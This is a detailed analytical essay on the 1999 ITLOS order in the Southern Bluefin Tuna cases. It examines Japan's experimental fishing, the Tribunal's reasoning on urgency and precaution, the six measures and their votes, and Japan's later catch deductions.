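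Critics objected that Japan's earlier proposals let catches rise after good results but not fall after bad ones, apart from a possible "payback", in which Japan would give up the same tonnage from its later quotas if the experiment turned out to have harmed the stock. Australia and New Zealand wanted a full schedule of quota changes before the fishing started. The independent scientists in the working group then proposed rules that included a test for payback. Japan accepted them, but Greig said that Australia and New Zealand rejected them. He added that the scientists did not think every rule had to be in place beforehand. On this record, Japan had moved some way towards its critics' position by 1999.

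Japan still had a strong interest in optimistic results. Greig said that pessimistic ones would make it "practically difficult" to persuade outsiders such as South Korea to join the Commission. Suzuki had written to Garcia that Japan was ready to cut the total catch if the results justified it, and he may well have meant it. But if Japan ran the experiment alone, its government would also decide whether they did. An agreed rule for when to cut the catch would have protected Australia and New Zealand from a biased decision and Japan from being suspected of making one.

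### Whether the extra catch was a threat

Japan argued that the fishing posed no added danger because the remaining catch in the last two weeks of August 1999 would be a few hundred tonnes, less than 3 per cent of what all countries took in a year. It added that Australia and New Zealand could hardly believe 2,000 tonnes would ruin the stock when they had been willing to consider up to 1,500. Greig also cited an Australian remark that taking 3,000 extra tonnes a year for three years, then 3,000 below the limit for three more, would not greatly reduce the chance of recovery.

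The remark about 3,000 tonnes is the best evidence for Japan, because it came from the other side. But it describes a guaranteed payback, and Japan's diplomatic note of 9 July 1999 promised one only if the programme had "a substantially negative impact on the stock". No one could have shown that. Japan was running the experiment because scientists could not tell whether the breeding stock was rising or falling while the world's boats took some 17,000 tonnes a year, so they had no means of isolating the effect of another 2,000. Crawford made this objection and added that the condition reversed the proper burden of proof. Tim Caughley, New Zealand's official representative, said that a payback is possible only if there are still fish left.

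Greig also argued that there had been "payback in advance". Over five years, he said, the three countries together had caught less than their combined limits, leaving about 750 tonnes unused even after the pilot. That amount would not have covered the 1999 catch. His calculation also leaves out Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan, whose boats fished the same stock and whose catches had grown over the same period.

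Campbell replied that the offer of 1,500 tonnes had been a concession, made for a joint programme with a sound design. The distinction is fair. A given tonnage does the same harm to the stock whoever catches it, but the test under the 1996 criteria was whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and a poorly designed experiment has fewer benefits.

### Who was blocking whom?

Togo told the judges that Australia and New Zealand were paralysing the Commission with their veto. On Japan's account, they kept rejecting the only thing that could reduce the scientific uncertainty. Greig said it made no sense to single out Japan's research as unilateral when each country had set its own catches for 1998 and 1999.

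Campbell replied that Japan was the isolated member, because Australia and New Zealand had proposed year after year to keep the limit as it was and Japan had refused. If refusing a proposal in a body that works by consensus counts as a veto, he said, then every member vetoes whatever it does not accept. Neither side has the better of this argument, since any member can block the others under a unanimity rule. But after the deadlock, Australia and New Zealand kept to the old limits, while Japan exceeded its own, relying on an exception whose terms required every member's agreement.

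### Was it commercial fishing in disguise?

Daryl Williams, Australia's Attorney-General, made this charge in his opening speech. Campbell pointed to the swap Japan offered in 1995, its attempt in 1997 to increase its share of the total catch, and its attempt in 1998 to raise the limit by at least 3,000 tonnes. He told the judges that 2,000 tonnes of southern bluefin would fetch 30 to 50 million US dollars in Japan.

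Japan answered that the 1998 programme had run at a substantial loss and that the 1999 one would do the same. It used one research vessel with government support and paid other boats to go to areas they would not have chosen. Greig showed the judges a map with a supplement of a million yen a day in one block and 400,000 in another. A million yen was worth about 9,000 US dollars in 1999, or roughly 360 to 600 kilograms of tuna at the price Campbell's estimate implies. The industry evidently did not expect to cover its costs on the experimental grounds, which fits its earlier reluctance to fish there.

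The two sides' figures are compatible, because Campbell was giving the value of the fish when sold and Greig was talking about profit after costs. Crawford pointed out that about two-thirds of the fish caught in the pilot were under three years old. This meant that each tonne removed more young fish from the stock, but it also suggests that profit was not the aim, since boats fishing for profit would presumably have looked for bigger fish.

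Australia and New Zealand also had commercial interests in the programme. Australia's proposal for random fishing by commercial boats put the cost at 9.4 million Australian dollars a year, which it equated to 1,429 tonnes of tuna. Henry Burmester, one of Australia's lawyers, told the judges that in a joint programme the applicants would normally have expected the extra catch to follow the national quotas. Out of 1,500 tonnes, Japan would have received about 774, Australia 672 and New Zealand 54. But Japan's longline fleet had left the squares in question, and most of Australia's catch was juveniles netted near its own coast.

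The evidence about the boats is therefore good reason to think their owners were not making easy money. It is weaker evidence about the government's motives, since the government might reasonably have paid for an unprofitable season in the hope of a larger quota for years afterwards. Japan said openly that it hoped the results would support a higher limit. That does not make the research a sham, because a sponsor can hope for a particular result and still run an honest experiment. But Japan had little reason to test its own view rigorously, and this shows in the thin coverage far from the known grounds.

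Burmester suggested a way around the question of motive. If the scientific benefits mattered so much to Japan, he said, it could fit its future experiments within its quota. If Japan had run the pilot that way, the boats would have needed the same supplements, and the stock would have lost no extra fish. The main scientific drawback would have been fewer hooks on the commercial grounds, which mattered because, according to Greig, Japan's fleet was the only one of the three whose catch rates the scientists could use. Japan's fishing industry would also have had less tuna to sell.

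## How did the Tribunal get from disputed evidence to a binding order?

Japan first argued that a court should not decide the scientific dispute. Hayashi reports that its written response described the case as "nothing more than a disagreement about a matter of science", namely how to estimate the stock and how to design an experiment that would improve the estimate. Japan said that nothing else really divided the parties, and a judge cannot determine the size of the stock by interpreting UNCLOS.

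The objection has some force. If the three countries' scientists had agreed on the state of the stock, their governments would probably have agreed on a quota, and Japan would have had no experiment to run. But the governments also disagreed about what each of them could do while the scientists argued, and more fishing in the unfished areas would not have settled that. Australia and New Zealand thought Japan needed their consent to exceed its last agreed catch, and Japan thought it did not.

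ITLOS dealt with the objection in paragraphs 42 to 44 of the order, finding that the parties' differences "also concern points of law". It took its test for whether a dispute existed from two older cases. In 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice had defined a dispute as a "disagreement on a point of law or fact" or a conflict of legal views or interests, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice had required that one side positively oppose the other's claim. ITLOS found that the test was met because Australia and New Zealand said that Japan had broken articles 64 and 116 to 119 of UNCLOS, and Japan denied it.

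The 1924 definition includes disagreements of fact, so it would have covered even the dispute that Japan described. Under UNCLOS, however, a court can hear only disputes about the treaty itself, so the judges needed a legal disagreement as well. By writing that the parties' differences "also" concerned points of law, they accepted that much of the dispute was scientific. In August 2000 the arbitrators dismissed the case on another ground and did not have to rule on Japan's objection, but they similarly remarked that the dispute did not seem to be confined to scientific judgment.

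The judges also found that the 1993 Convention did not appear to rule out the UNCLOS procedure. They still had to decide whether the state of the fishery called for an order.

### From depletion to caution

Twenty-two judges had one week after the hearing to answer it. Shearer, in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer*, mentions "extreme time pressure". (Shearer was a law professor in Sydney. Australia and New Zealand jointly chose him for this case because the bench had a Japanese judge but none from either of their countries.) The judges wrote the order in the traditional form, as a string of more than fifty clauses that each begin with "considering". Hayashi finds the reasoning hard to follow, because they listed the factors without showing how one led to another. A reader has to supply some of the links. In outline, paragraphs 63 to 85 run like this:

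| Step | What the judges wrote | Paragraphs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A court may order interim measures to protect the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. | 67 | Text of UNCLOS |
| 2 | Conserving the living resources of the sea is part of protecting the marine environment. | 70 | Interpretation of UNCLOS |
| 3 | The parties do not disagree that the stock is severely depleted, is at its historically lowest levels and gives cause for serious biological concern. | 71 | Agreed fact |
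| 4 | Australia and New Zealand say the experimental catch could endanger the stock. Japan says it adds no threat and is necessary for a better assessment. | 72–74 | Rival claims, no finding |
| 5 | Commercial fishing will go on through 1999 and beyond, and the catches of countries outside the 1993 Convention have risen considerably since 1996. | 75–76 | Agreed fact |
| 6 | In the circumstances the parties should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock. | 77 | Judgment |
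| 7 | Scientists are uncertain which measures would conserve the stock, and the parties do not agree on whether past measures have improved it. | 79 | Agreed fact |
| 8 | The Tribunal "cannot conclusively assess" the evidence, but measures are urgent, to preserve the parties' rights and avert further deterioration. | 80 | Judgment |
| 9 | Experimental fishing should not take any party's total above its last agreed level, except under agreed criteria. | 81 | Judgment |
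| 10 | Japan has promised to end the 1999 programme by 31 August but has promised nothing about later years, so measures are appropriate. | 82–85 | Agreed fact, then judgment |

Japan had accepted every fact the judges relied on, and had put some of them forward itself. It had stressed the growing catches of countries outside the Commission to show that its own extra fishing was a small part of the problem. The judges counted the same growth as a reason for caution, presumably because a stock that other fleets are fishing harder each year can withstand less experimental fishing.

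The sentence about the marine environment gave the Tribunal a second ground for an order, although Hayashi points out that none of the parties had raised the environment. Once the judges counted fish as part of the environment, a serious threat to the tuna was reason enough to act, regardless of whose rights were at stake. In *Declaration by Judge Warioba*, Warioba (1999) objected that everything people do at sea affects the environment, and that the Tribunal should bring it in only when a party asks or when it is absolutely necessary and urgent. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*, Laing agreed with the order but wanted the protection of rights to remain the "main engine" of such measures, because scientists might disagree about the harm.

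The finding about depletion supports the rest of the argument. Its wording comes almost straight from the Scientific Committee reports that Crawford had quoted, though the judges changed "historically low levels" to the slightly stronger "historically lowest levels". The statement that the parties did not disagree is also slightly overstated, since Greig had disputed the Committee's phrase. But Japan never claimed that the stock was healthy. Its written response described a stock "recovering from historic lows", and Shearer records that all three countries agreed that it was low. They disagreed about whether it was now recovering.

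The phrase "further deterioration" in paragraph 80 is awkward because, if Japan was right, the stock was growing. The judges had noted one paragraph earlier that the parties disagreed on this. The judges may have meant only that the stock must not fall again from its low level, but a reader could easily take the phrase as a finding for Australia and New Zealand.

In the same sentence, the judges said they could not conclusively assess the evidence and found that measures were urgent. This is the largest jump in the argument, and they did not explain why uncertainty should favour a halt. A court that demanded proof of harm would have refused to order one. The judges were probably weighing the consequences of each possible mistake. Stopping a harmless programme would lose Japan some fish and some data, while allowing a harmful one would damage a stock that was already very low and whose fish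 take at least eight years to mature.

That comparison omits the fact that a halt would also prolong the uncertainty that had caused the dispute. The four independent scientists had said that only fishing in the unfished areas was likely to settle the argument soon. The judges recorded Japan's claim that the programme was necessary for a more reliable assessment, but neither accepted nor rejected it.

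Kwiatkowska (2000), in *Southern Bluefin Tuna (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)*, a case note from the Netherlands Institute for the Law of the Sea, suggests that the Tribunal might well have appointed its own expert, as Article 289 of UNCLOS allows, if it had been deciding the merits. For an interim order in a four-week proceeding, the judges had only the parties' scientists to rely on. They recorded that Beddington had testified but did not use his evidence in their reasons.

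### What the judges did not find

The judges did not find that Japan's programme was harming the stock or that it was commercial fishing in disguise. The claim that the catch "could endanger the existence" of the stock appears in the order only as an argument made by Australia and New Zealand. The judges called it an experimental fishing programme throughout, as Japan did, and did not discuss the dispute over its squares, observers and decision rules.

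The judges did not need to decide whether the experimental fishing addressed a good scientific question, because their conclusion concerned the size of the catch. If the total stayed within the last agreed level, the stock would lose no more fish than the parties had once accepted. If it went above that level, the extra catch would need the other parties' agreement, however good the science. Burmester had suggested something close to this at the hearing, when he said that Japan could fit its experiments within its quota.

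The judges also made no finding that Japan had broken the law, which Shearer thought was too timid. He would have found, on a preliminary view, that Japan was in breach, and ordered Japan alone to suspend its programme. In his view the Tribunal had acted "less as a court of law and more as an agency of diplomacy". He started from the undisputed fact that Japan had fished above its last agreed quota for two years without the others' consent. He wrote that neither treaty recognises the concept of "experimental fishing". The Commission could have approved such a programme as part of its research, but it had not.

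Shearer's approach suits a court that cannot judge the science, since it needs no facts about the stock. But it depends on whether a quota that nobody had renewed could still limit Japan, which the parties disputed and which was for the arbitrators to decide. Laing thought that one or two of the measures already came "rather close to the province of the arbitral tribunal", and a declaration that Japan was in breach would have come closer still. He also noted that the Tribunal had not explicitly reversed the burden of proof. It did not require Japan to prove that the programme was safe, and Laing thought such questions were best left to the arbitrators.

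The judges also had no scientific basis for saying that the old catch limit was safe. Warioba made this his main objection. He argued that the parties disagreed about the total allowable catch because they read the science differently, and that a Tribunal that admits it cannot assess the science "has no basis" for an order that sets one. *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (Churchill, 2000), a commentary by a law lecturer at Cardiff, adds that the Tribunal had no evidence that the old limit was precautionary or would stop the stock from shrinking further.

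The judges used the 1989 catch limit because it was the last one that all three countries had accepted, which a court can establish without a model of the stock. They did not present it as a safe catch, and scientists were still arguing about whether the stock had grown under it. The judges also had a precedent, which Burmester had cited to them. In 1972 the International Court of Justice limited British and West German catches off Iceland while it decided a fisheries dispute and, according to Churchill, used the average of the previous five years. A limit of this kind holds catches at an earlier level, but whether it protects the fish depends on whether that level was too high, and the Tribunal did not know if it was.

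### What was urgent about a programme with four days to run?

ITLOS could act before the arbitrators were in place only if "the urgency of the situation" required it. On 19 August Japan's agent, Togo, gave the judges a "clear commitment" that the 1999 programme would end by 31 August. The Tribunal made the order on 27 August.

Judge Vukas thought this settled the matter (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas*). He was the only judge to vote against every part of the order, although he agreed that the arbitrators appeared to have jurisdiction. He wrote that stopping the programme four days early would have "only a symbolic value", because it would save perhaps a hundred tonnes of tuna. That is about 0.6 per cent of the world's annual catch, which Japan estimated at 16,500 tonnes.

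Vukas added that the arbitrators would soon be able to order any measures the situation required themselves. He wrote that Japan had named its arbitrator on 13 August. Kwiatkowska gives the same date, which is more likely to be right than Hayashi's September. With two of the five arbitrators in place, Vukas expected the whole panel to be ready before the end of 1999.

Japan had asked for a still stricter test. Nisuke Ando, one of its lawyers, argued that a court can grant interim measures only to prevent irreparable damage, as the International Court of Justice requires, and that the damage must also be imminent. In Japan's view, this required showing that the stock could not recover. Japan pointed out that the applicants themselves wanted it to give up tonnage later to make up for its experimental catch, and argued that damage a state can make up for is not irreparable.

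Burmester answered that article 290 does not contain the word "irreparable" and that its drafters had deliberately given courts under UNCLOS wider powers than the International Court of Justice had. He added that fisheries science could never be exact enough to prove irreparable harm. The judges did not mention irreparability, and Hayashi concludes that they tacitly accepted a less strict standard. Laing welcomed this because he thought irreparability too strict a test for the range of cases the Tribunal would hear. He pointed out that UNCLOS generally uses "serious", "significant" or "substantial" to describe harm.

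The applicants still had to show urgency, though only four days of the 1999 programme remained. The Tribunal reasoned that Japan had planned the programme for three years and had made no commitment about 2000 or 2001. This reasoning is weak on its own. If Japan kept to the season of its first two programmes, its boats would not resume experimental fishing until the middle of 2000, and by then the arbitrators would have had months to stop them.

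Judge Treves supported the order in *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, but he accepted that there is no urgency under paragraph 5 if the arbitrators could grant the same measures in time to protect the parties' rights. He also accepted that a collapse of the stock in the months before they could act was "uncertain and unlikely". He thought the measures were urgent because the stock had been deteriorating for years and the trend had to be stopped. He counted each further step in that decline as serious harm "because of its cumulative effect towards the collapse of the stock".

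The cumulative argument answers Japan's comparison of a few hundred tonnes with the world catch, because any single year's excess can be made to look small beside the total. Three years at about 2,000 tonnes would be roughly 6,000, as much as Japan's old allocation for a whole year. But the argument applies to every tonne anyone catches, including the 5,265 that Australia could go on taking. It also depends on the stock still being in decline, which Japan denied. Judge Treves admitted this second difficulty, writing that because scientists were unsure whether the stock had recently improved, the Tribunal could find urgency only by assessing it with prudence and caution.

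Laing instead agreed with Australia's lawyers that urgency attaches to the activity that causes the harm and "not necessarily the harm itself". On this view, a court can act now if heavy fishing today is likely to make a stock disappear in twenty years. This is sensible for a fish that matures so late, because damage to the breeding stock appears years after the catch that caused it. It fits the four-day problem less well, since the fishing was about to stop. Laing could reply that the activity was a three-year programme and was only pausing. He also thought the question was whether measures were "appropriate", with urgency as one consideration among several.

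There was a better argument for acting in August, though the judges did not spell it out. By the end of that month, Japan had caught about 2,200 tonnes in its experimental fishing. If it went on to catch its full ordinary allocation in the rest of 1999, its total catch would exceed that allocation before the arbitrators could act. Only an order made by autumn at the latest could require Japan to count the experimental catch against its ordinary allocation for that year. The argument depends on commercial fishing continuing through 1999, which the judges had noted it would. It is not conclusive, because the arbitrators could have made Japan deduct the same tonnage in 2000.

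Vukas ended by questioning the good faith of everyone who fished for the tuna. None of them, he wrote, intended to reduce their regular catch in the remaining months of 1999, "notwithstanding their pretended concern" for the stock. Six of his colleagues gave him some support on the substance. In the *Joint Declaration of Vice-President Wolfrum and Judges Caminos, Marotta Rangel, Yankov, Anderson* (1999), they wrote that the evidence showed a stock "presently in a poor state", and that catch cuts by everyone in the fishery in the immediate short term would help it recover over the medium to long term.

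The Tribunal did not order cuts by everyone, even if they would have helped, because nobody had asked for them, Shearer explains. In his view, it could not have closed the fishery or halved the catch on its own initiative, however alarming the evidence. The lack of a cut therefore reflects what the applicants requested more than how serious the judges thought the danger was, though Vukas was hard on New Zealand, which had sought a lower limit in the Commission and failed to get one. Australia and New Zealand also treated the old limit as the precautionary one, which was easier to do because it did not require their own boats to catch less.

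Scholars were almost as dissatisfied as Vukas with the Tribunal's treatment of urgency. Churchill reports that Kwiatkowska, in a longer article on the case, called it "disquieting". The criticism seems justified if we consider only the written reasons. In paragraph 80 the Tribunal asserts urgency, and the only explanation that follows concerns fishing that Japan might do the next year. Treves and Laing gave better reasons than the order does, but they were not writing for the Tribunal, and they disagreed about whether the harm had to be urgent.

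### The principle that the judges did not name

Australia and New Zealand explicitly invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that states must apply it when an action threatens serious or irreversible damage and scientists are unsure of its effects, and that it requires "caution and vigilance in decision-making". Japan denied that the principle was part of customary international law, the rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them as law.

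The judges used the words "precautionary principle" in the order only when reciting what the applicants wanted. In their own reasons they used a similar phrase, "prudence and caution", but wrote that the parties "should" act this way, while the measures on catches and experimental fishing use "shall". Kwiatkowska takes "should" as a sign that the judges regarded precaution as non-binding.

The Tribunal had reason to be careful about ruling that the precautionary principle was customary law, because such a ruling would have had consequences for every state and every fishery. Treves said that he fully understood this reluctance, since other courts had recently avoided the same question. Laing thought that nobody could settle it on the material before the Tribunal. Shearer doubted that the principle could definitively answer every question of environmental policy. He quoted the Chilean jurist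 Francisco Orrego Vicuña, who had written that scientific uncertainty is normal in fisheries management and that nobody could fish if uncertainty alone were enough to stop an activity.

Each of these three judges still read the order as precautionary. Shearer wrote that the measures were "rightly based upon considerations deriving from a precautionary approach". Laing found it "evident" that the Tribunal had adopted such an approach, and he preferred "approach" to "principle" because it leaves more flexibility. He argued that UNCLOS itself is precautionary, since its articles on fishing repeatedly put conservation first and article 290 lets a court act against serious harm before it decides the case.

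Treves went furthest in explaining how precaution works in a court. The Tribunal had told the parties to be cautious in their future conduct, he wrote, but it also needed to be cautious when it assessed whether the situation was urgent. He regretted that the order did not say so. He thought the Tribunal could apply caution in this way without deciding whether precaution was customary law, because caution is part of the purpose of interim measures, which keep the facts from changing before the final judgment. He noted that Italian lawyers call them *misure cautelari*, and that the Spanish and Portuguese names are similar.

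Hayashi disagrees with this reading. He thinks the Tribunal clearly did not apply a precautionary approach, since it did not order an immediate end to experimental fishing as the applicants had asked. This seems too strict, because the applicants' own version of the principle calls for caution without prescribing a particular measure, and the judges acted before anyone had proved harm. Churchill's doubt about the old limit is a stronger objection, because the judges were much less cautious about how much fishing to allow than about when to act.

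Later writers have mostly followed the separate opinions. Schiffman (2005) credits Laing, Treves and Shearer with helping to define a precautionary approach in fisheries. A later book chapter, *Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention*, describes the Tribunal as having "laid the cornerstone" on the subject. That is a large claim for an order in which the judges avoided the term, and it rests largely on the three judges' separate opinions.

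### If the parties had disputed the depletion too

The judges' argument, as written, depended on the agreed fact in paragraph 71 that the stock was depleted. If Japan had denied this with the support of credible scientists, the judges would have had another pair of rival claims, like those about the experimental catch, which they recorded and left undecided. They would still have known that commercial fishing would continue, that outsiders were catching more and that scientists disagreed. But those facts could apply to a great many fisheries, and if they were enough, a court would have to stop almost any extra catch that a neighbour complained about.

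The judges could have tried to weigh the evidence on depletion themselves. They had written only that they could not "conclusively" assess the science, which left room for a provisional view, and several of them showed they could form one. Treves judged that an early collapse was unlikely, and the six judges of the joint declaration relied on what "the scientific evidence presented to the Tribunal indicates". But the Tribunal would have needed to say how much evidence of depletion is enough for an interim order, and the order contains no such standard. The Tribunal would also have needed better scientific help than two teams working for the parties.

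Shearer's approach would hold whatever the size of the stock, because it depends on whether Japan needed the consent of Australia and New Zealand before exceeding its last agreed catch. A court that took this approach would be protecting their right to a say in that decision. Treves, by contrast, understood the rights at stake as concerning the conservation of the stock, so on his reasoning a threat to those rights would still require a threat to the fish.

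The remaining possibility is to apply precaution to the depletion as well, so that a credible claim that the stock is in danger would be enough. This would make the principle very easy to trigger. Even the applicants' version begins with a threat of serious or irreversible damage and applies to uncertainty about the effects of an action. Laing, though sympathetic, warned that fisheries managers should be slow to shift the burden of proof, because this could be unfair to fishermen unless scientists became more certain about the probable damage.

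Australia and New Zealand did not face this difficulty because Japanese scientists had sat on the Scientific Committee and joined in describing the stock as depleted. That description helped the applicants more before the Tribunal than their expert witness did. It also gives states that expect to end up in court over a fishery an uncomfortable incentive to keep their scientists from signing such statements.

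## What did the order forbid, and what did it still allow?

The judges prescribed six measures, lettered (a) to (f), to last until the arbitrators decided the case. They voted on each one separately, and Judge Vukas, who saw no urgency, opposed them all. In outline, the measures in the ITLOS order were:

| Measure | What Australia, Japan and New Zealand had to do | Votes | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
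| (a) | Each shall ensure that no action aggravates or extends the dispute. | 20–2 | Eiriksson, Vukas |
| (b) | Each shall ensure that no action gets in the way of carrying out the arbitrators' final decision. | 20–2 | Eiriksson, Vukas |
| (c) | Each shall keep its yearly catch within its last agreed allocation, unless the three agree otherwise. The 1999 experimental catch counts. | 18–4 | Vukas, Warioba, Yamamoto, Zhao |
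| (d) | Each shall refrain from experimental fishing, unless the other two agree or it counts the catch against its allocation. | 20–2 | Vukas, Yamamoto |
| (e) | The three should resume negotiations without delay on conserving and managing the stock. | 21–1 | Vukas |
| (f) | The three should make further efforts to reach agreement with others who fish the stock. | 20–2 | Vukas, Warioba |

The change from "shall" to "should" matters because UNCLOS requires states to comply promptly with interim measures. Shearer contrasts this with the International Court of Justice, whose statute refers only to "indicating" them. A state that exceeded its limit under (c) would have broken a binding order. It is harder to see how a state could break a measure under which it "should" seek agreement, unless it refused to talk at all.

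In measure (e), the judges granted a weak version of Japan's counter-request, urging the parties to negotiate but leaving out the six-month deadline and the panel of scientists that Japan had wanted. Neither side had asked for measure (f). Kwiatkowska notes that the judges based it on a rule that lets the Tribunal prescribe measures different from those requested.

### A limit on the catch, not on research

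The limits in (c) were 5,265 tonnes for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand, which add up to the old total of 11,750. Under (d), Japan could still run any experiment within its 6,065 tonnes, even one that sent its whole fleet to the squares that commercial boats had abandoned. It could also have continued the 1999 programme for its last four days, as long as it counted the catch against that limit. Research that involved no catch, such as reanalysing old records, was outside the measure. Tagging probably was too, since scientists release the fish they tag.

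Measure (d) mattered because Japan had been counting its experimental catch separately from its commercial catch, although both were part of its yearly catch. According to CCSBT's *Review of Southern Bluefin Tuna Fisheries of Japan* (2003), which gives Japan's own figures, its commercial boats caught 6,038 tonnes in 1998, just under the old allocation. The pilot programme caught another 1,464 tonnes. Under (d), Japan could no longer argue that research fish should be counted separately.

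Without measure (c), Japan could also have easily avoided (d). Japan maintained that no quota bound it once the Commission had failed to agree on one. If the judges had barred only experimental fishing, Japan could have raised its own commercial limit by 2,000 tonnes and sent the same boats to the same squares. Measure (c) set the limit that any experimental catch would count against.

Under this rule, a state must use fish for research that it would otherwise have sold. That gives it a good reason to take no more than the experiment needs, but also a reason to do less research, including research that would help everyone who fishes the stock. A state could avoid this loss only by persuading the other two to let it take extra fish, which Japan had tried and failed to do.

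The three states could also lift the limits by agreement, without meeting any scientific condition. If they had all agreed in September 1999 to catch 20,000 tonnes, they would not have broken measure (c). The measure therefore protected each state's right to be consulted more reliably than it protected the fish. It also did not restrict which fish they caught, so Australia, which already caught mostly juveniles, could fill its whole allocation with them.

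### What the applicants did not get

Australia and New Zealand had asked for an immediate end to Japan's unilateral experimental fishing, but the order allowed it within the quota. They had also asked for a limit on Japan's catch, and the judges limited the catches of all three countries. The applicants had already kept to their old allocations, but the order made this a legal duty. The judges also left the precautionary principle out of the measures. They granted almost as written only the two general requests that became measures (a) and (b).

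The applicants lost most on the deduction for past experiments. They wanted Japan to give up the tonnage it had taken experimentally in both 1998 and 1999, a total of 3,662 tonnes (1,464 + 2,198). Deducting all of it from a single year's quota would have left Japan 2,403 tonnes to catch commercially. The judges counted only the 1999 catch, which made the deduction 40 per cent smaller than the applicants wanted.

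The judges did not explain why they deducted Japan's 1999 experimental catch but not its 1998 catch. The most likely reason is that 1999 was not over, so a yearly limit could sensibly include everything Japan had caught since the season opened. The 1998 season had ended, and making Japan give up that catch would have looked more like a remedy for a past wrong, which was for the arbitrators to grant. The judges wrote that their deduction was "without prejudice" to what the arbitrators might decide, so Australia and New Zealand could still seek a remedy for the 1998 catch.

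Japan had promised to offset its experimental catch only if the programme turned out to harm the stock, but (c) required it to offset the 1999 tonnage whether or not anyone could show harm.

### How Japan paid back the 1999 catch

The judges wrote only that "account shall be taken" of the experimental catch in calculating the catches for 1999 and 2000. They did not say how much Japan should deduct in each year. Serdy relates that Japan announced a first instalment of 700 tonnes for the season already under way and held the rest over. The sums then went as follows:

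- **Limit for 1999:** 6,065 − 700 = 5,365 tonnes.
- **Commercial catch in 1999:** 5,354 tonnes, which was 11 below the limit. Japan had therefore given up 711 tonnes.
- **Still to deduct:** 2,198 − 711 = 1,487 tonnes.
- **Limit for 2000:** 6,065 − 1,487 = 4,578 tonnes.

Japan caught 7,552 tonnes in 1999, including its experimental catch, well over its annual allocation of 6,065 tonnes. This did not break the order, because the judges allowed Japan to balance its catch against its allocations over two years. Adding the 4,578 tonnes for 2000 gives 12,130 tonnes, exactly twice the annual allocation.

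One year would not have been enough to deduct all 2,198 tonnes, because Japan's fleet had already caught too much by the time the judges made their order. In written answers on the ITLOS website, Japan said the fleet fished off Tasmania and South Africa from April to August, then in the southern Indian Ocean from September to December. By 10 August 1999, when Japan closed the first two grounds, its boats had caught 4,052 tonnes there. Deducting the full amount in 1999 would have left a limit of 3,867 tonnes, so Japan could not have complied even if it had stopped fishing for the rest of the year.

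Japan could have deducted more than 700 tonnes that year, though. It had planned to catch 4,720 tonnes on the first two grounds, and its boats had already left 668 of those uncaught. After allowing for tuna that boats caught while fishing for other species, the new limit left about 1,100 tonnes for the southern Indian Ocean, where Japan had planned to take 1,345. The fleet might otherwise have made up some of its shortfall there, so the limit was a real cut, but a good deal milder than a cut of 700 tonnes.

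The order restricted Japan more heavily in 2000, when Japan reduced the allocation for each ground by about a quarter and cut the number of boats licensed to fish for southern bluefin from 227 to 172. Its boats stayed within the reduced limits on the two grounds they fished before August, according to CCSBT figures. The arbitrators then revoked the order, and in September Japan restored its limit to 6,065 tonnes. It allocated all of the extra 1,487 tonnes to the southern Indian Ocean, the only one of the three grounds still to be fished, and sent 27 more boats there. Japan caught 6,027 tonnes that year.

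Over the two years Japan therefore caught 13,579 tonnes, 1,449 more than its allocations allowed. It had scheduled two-thirds of the deduction for 2000, as the judges' wording permitted, but the order ended before that part took effect. The three governments later had to bargain over the 711 tonnes that Japan had already given up.

### Reports on compliance

The judges also ordered each state to report by 6 October 1999 on what it had done to comply, and authorised the Tribunal's president to ask for more information later. Vukas again cast the only vote against. The three states met in Canberra that September, as measure (e) urged, but did not settle the dispute. Serdy, citing the Tribunal's yearbook, says they reported progress on a system of trade records to help manage the global catch and on a plan to bring other major fishing countries into the 1993 Convention.

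The judges set up no inspections, so they depended on each government's reports on its own fleet. A limit in tonnes at least suits this kind of supervision. If the judges had instead allowed experimental fishing that met some standard of scientific quality, someone would have had to judge each programme, and the parties' scientists had not been able to agree on such judgments in a year of talks.

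### Eiriksson's objection to measures (a) and (b)

The other dissenter, Judge Eiriksson, supported the limits on catches and experiments but voted against the two general duties (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Eiriksson*). He accepted that states should avoid aggravating a dispute while a court is considering it, but he objected to making this a binding rule when a government "cannot be entirely clear" whether a particular act would fall under it. His example was Australia's refusal to let Japanese boats use its ports. He thought that if the judges wanted to deal with that, they should have done so in a specific measure.

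One reply is that courts often include such a duty. Shearer calls it a "traditional" interim measure, one that the Tribunal could prescribe even if nobody asked for it. A court cannot foresee every way three governments might worsen a dispute, and a general duty covers the rest. Eiriksson was also less strict about (e) and (f), which he thought had "clear and specific objectives". Making "further efforts to reach agreement" is hardly more precise than not aggravating a dispute, although a state risks less by misjudging (e) or (f) because they are worded with "should".

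Still, Eiriksson had a point, and Serdy gives a supporting example. Japan had presented the results of its 1998 pilot to the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, a separate fisheries body, but did not present the 1999 results there. Serdy suggests that Japan may have feared breaching measure (a), or that the 1999 results may have been less helpful to its case. Both explanations are guesses by a former member of Australia's legal team. But a duty vague enough to give a government a reason, or an excuse, to withhold data was poorly suited to a dispute about missing data. The judges would have lost little by leaving (a) out, because the specific limits in (c) and (d) already dealt with the conduct that had brought the parties to court.

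### The votes against the cap

Measure (c) drew the most opposition. Zhao gave no reasons, and the ITLOS case page lists no opinion by him. Vukas thought the proposed limit on Japan only followed from the experimental catch and was not urgent in itself, since the applicants had not offered to limit their own fishing. The main objection to his view is that the cap also covered 2000, for which Japan had promised nothing.

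Warioba wrote that he did not disagree with the substance of (c), but he doubted that the judges had a scientific basis for a catch limit and thought the arbitrators should decide whether to set one. Yet he voted for (d), under which a state could count its experimental catch against the allocation "as prescribed in subparagraph (c)". Without (c), that part of (d) would have had no binding figure to refer to. The judges left the arbitrators free to choose a different limit.

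Yamamoto, the Japanese judge, voted against both (c) and (d). His only published reasons concern (d), in an opinion he wrote with Judge Park, who voted for both measures. In *Separate Opinion of Judges Yamamoto and Park* (1999), they argued that if Japan had to suspend its experimental fishing, then in fairness Australia should have had to suspend its "retaliatory measures" against Japanese boats. These were its refusal to give the boats access to its fishing grounds and ports. They wrote that the measures would have no reason to exist once their cause had gone.

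The dates do not fit this account very well. The passage they quote from Japan's own response dates Australia's refusal to the start of 1998, months before the pilot began, and attributes it to the lack of an agreed catch limit. But this may help their conclusion, because measure (c) set a temporary limit and so removed the reason Japan had described.

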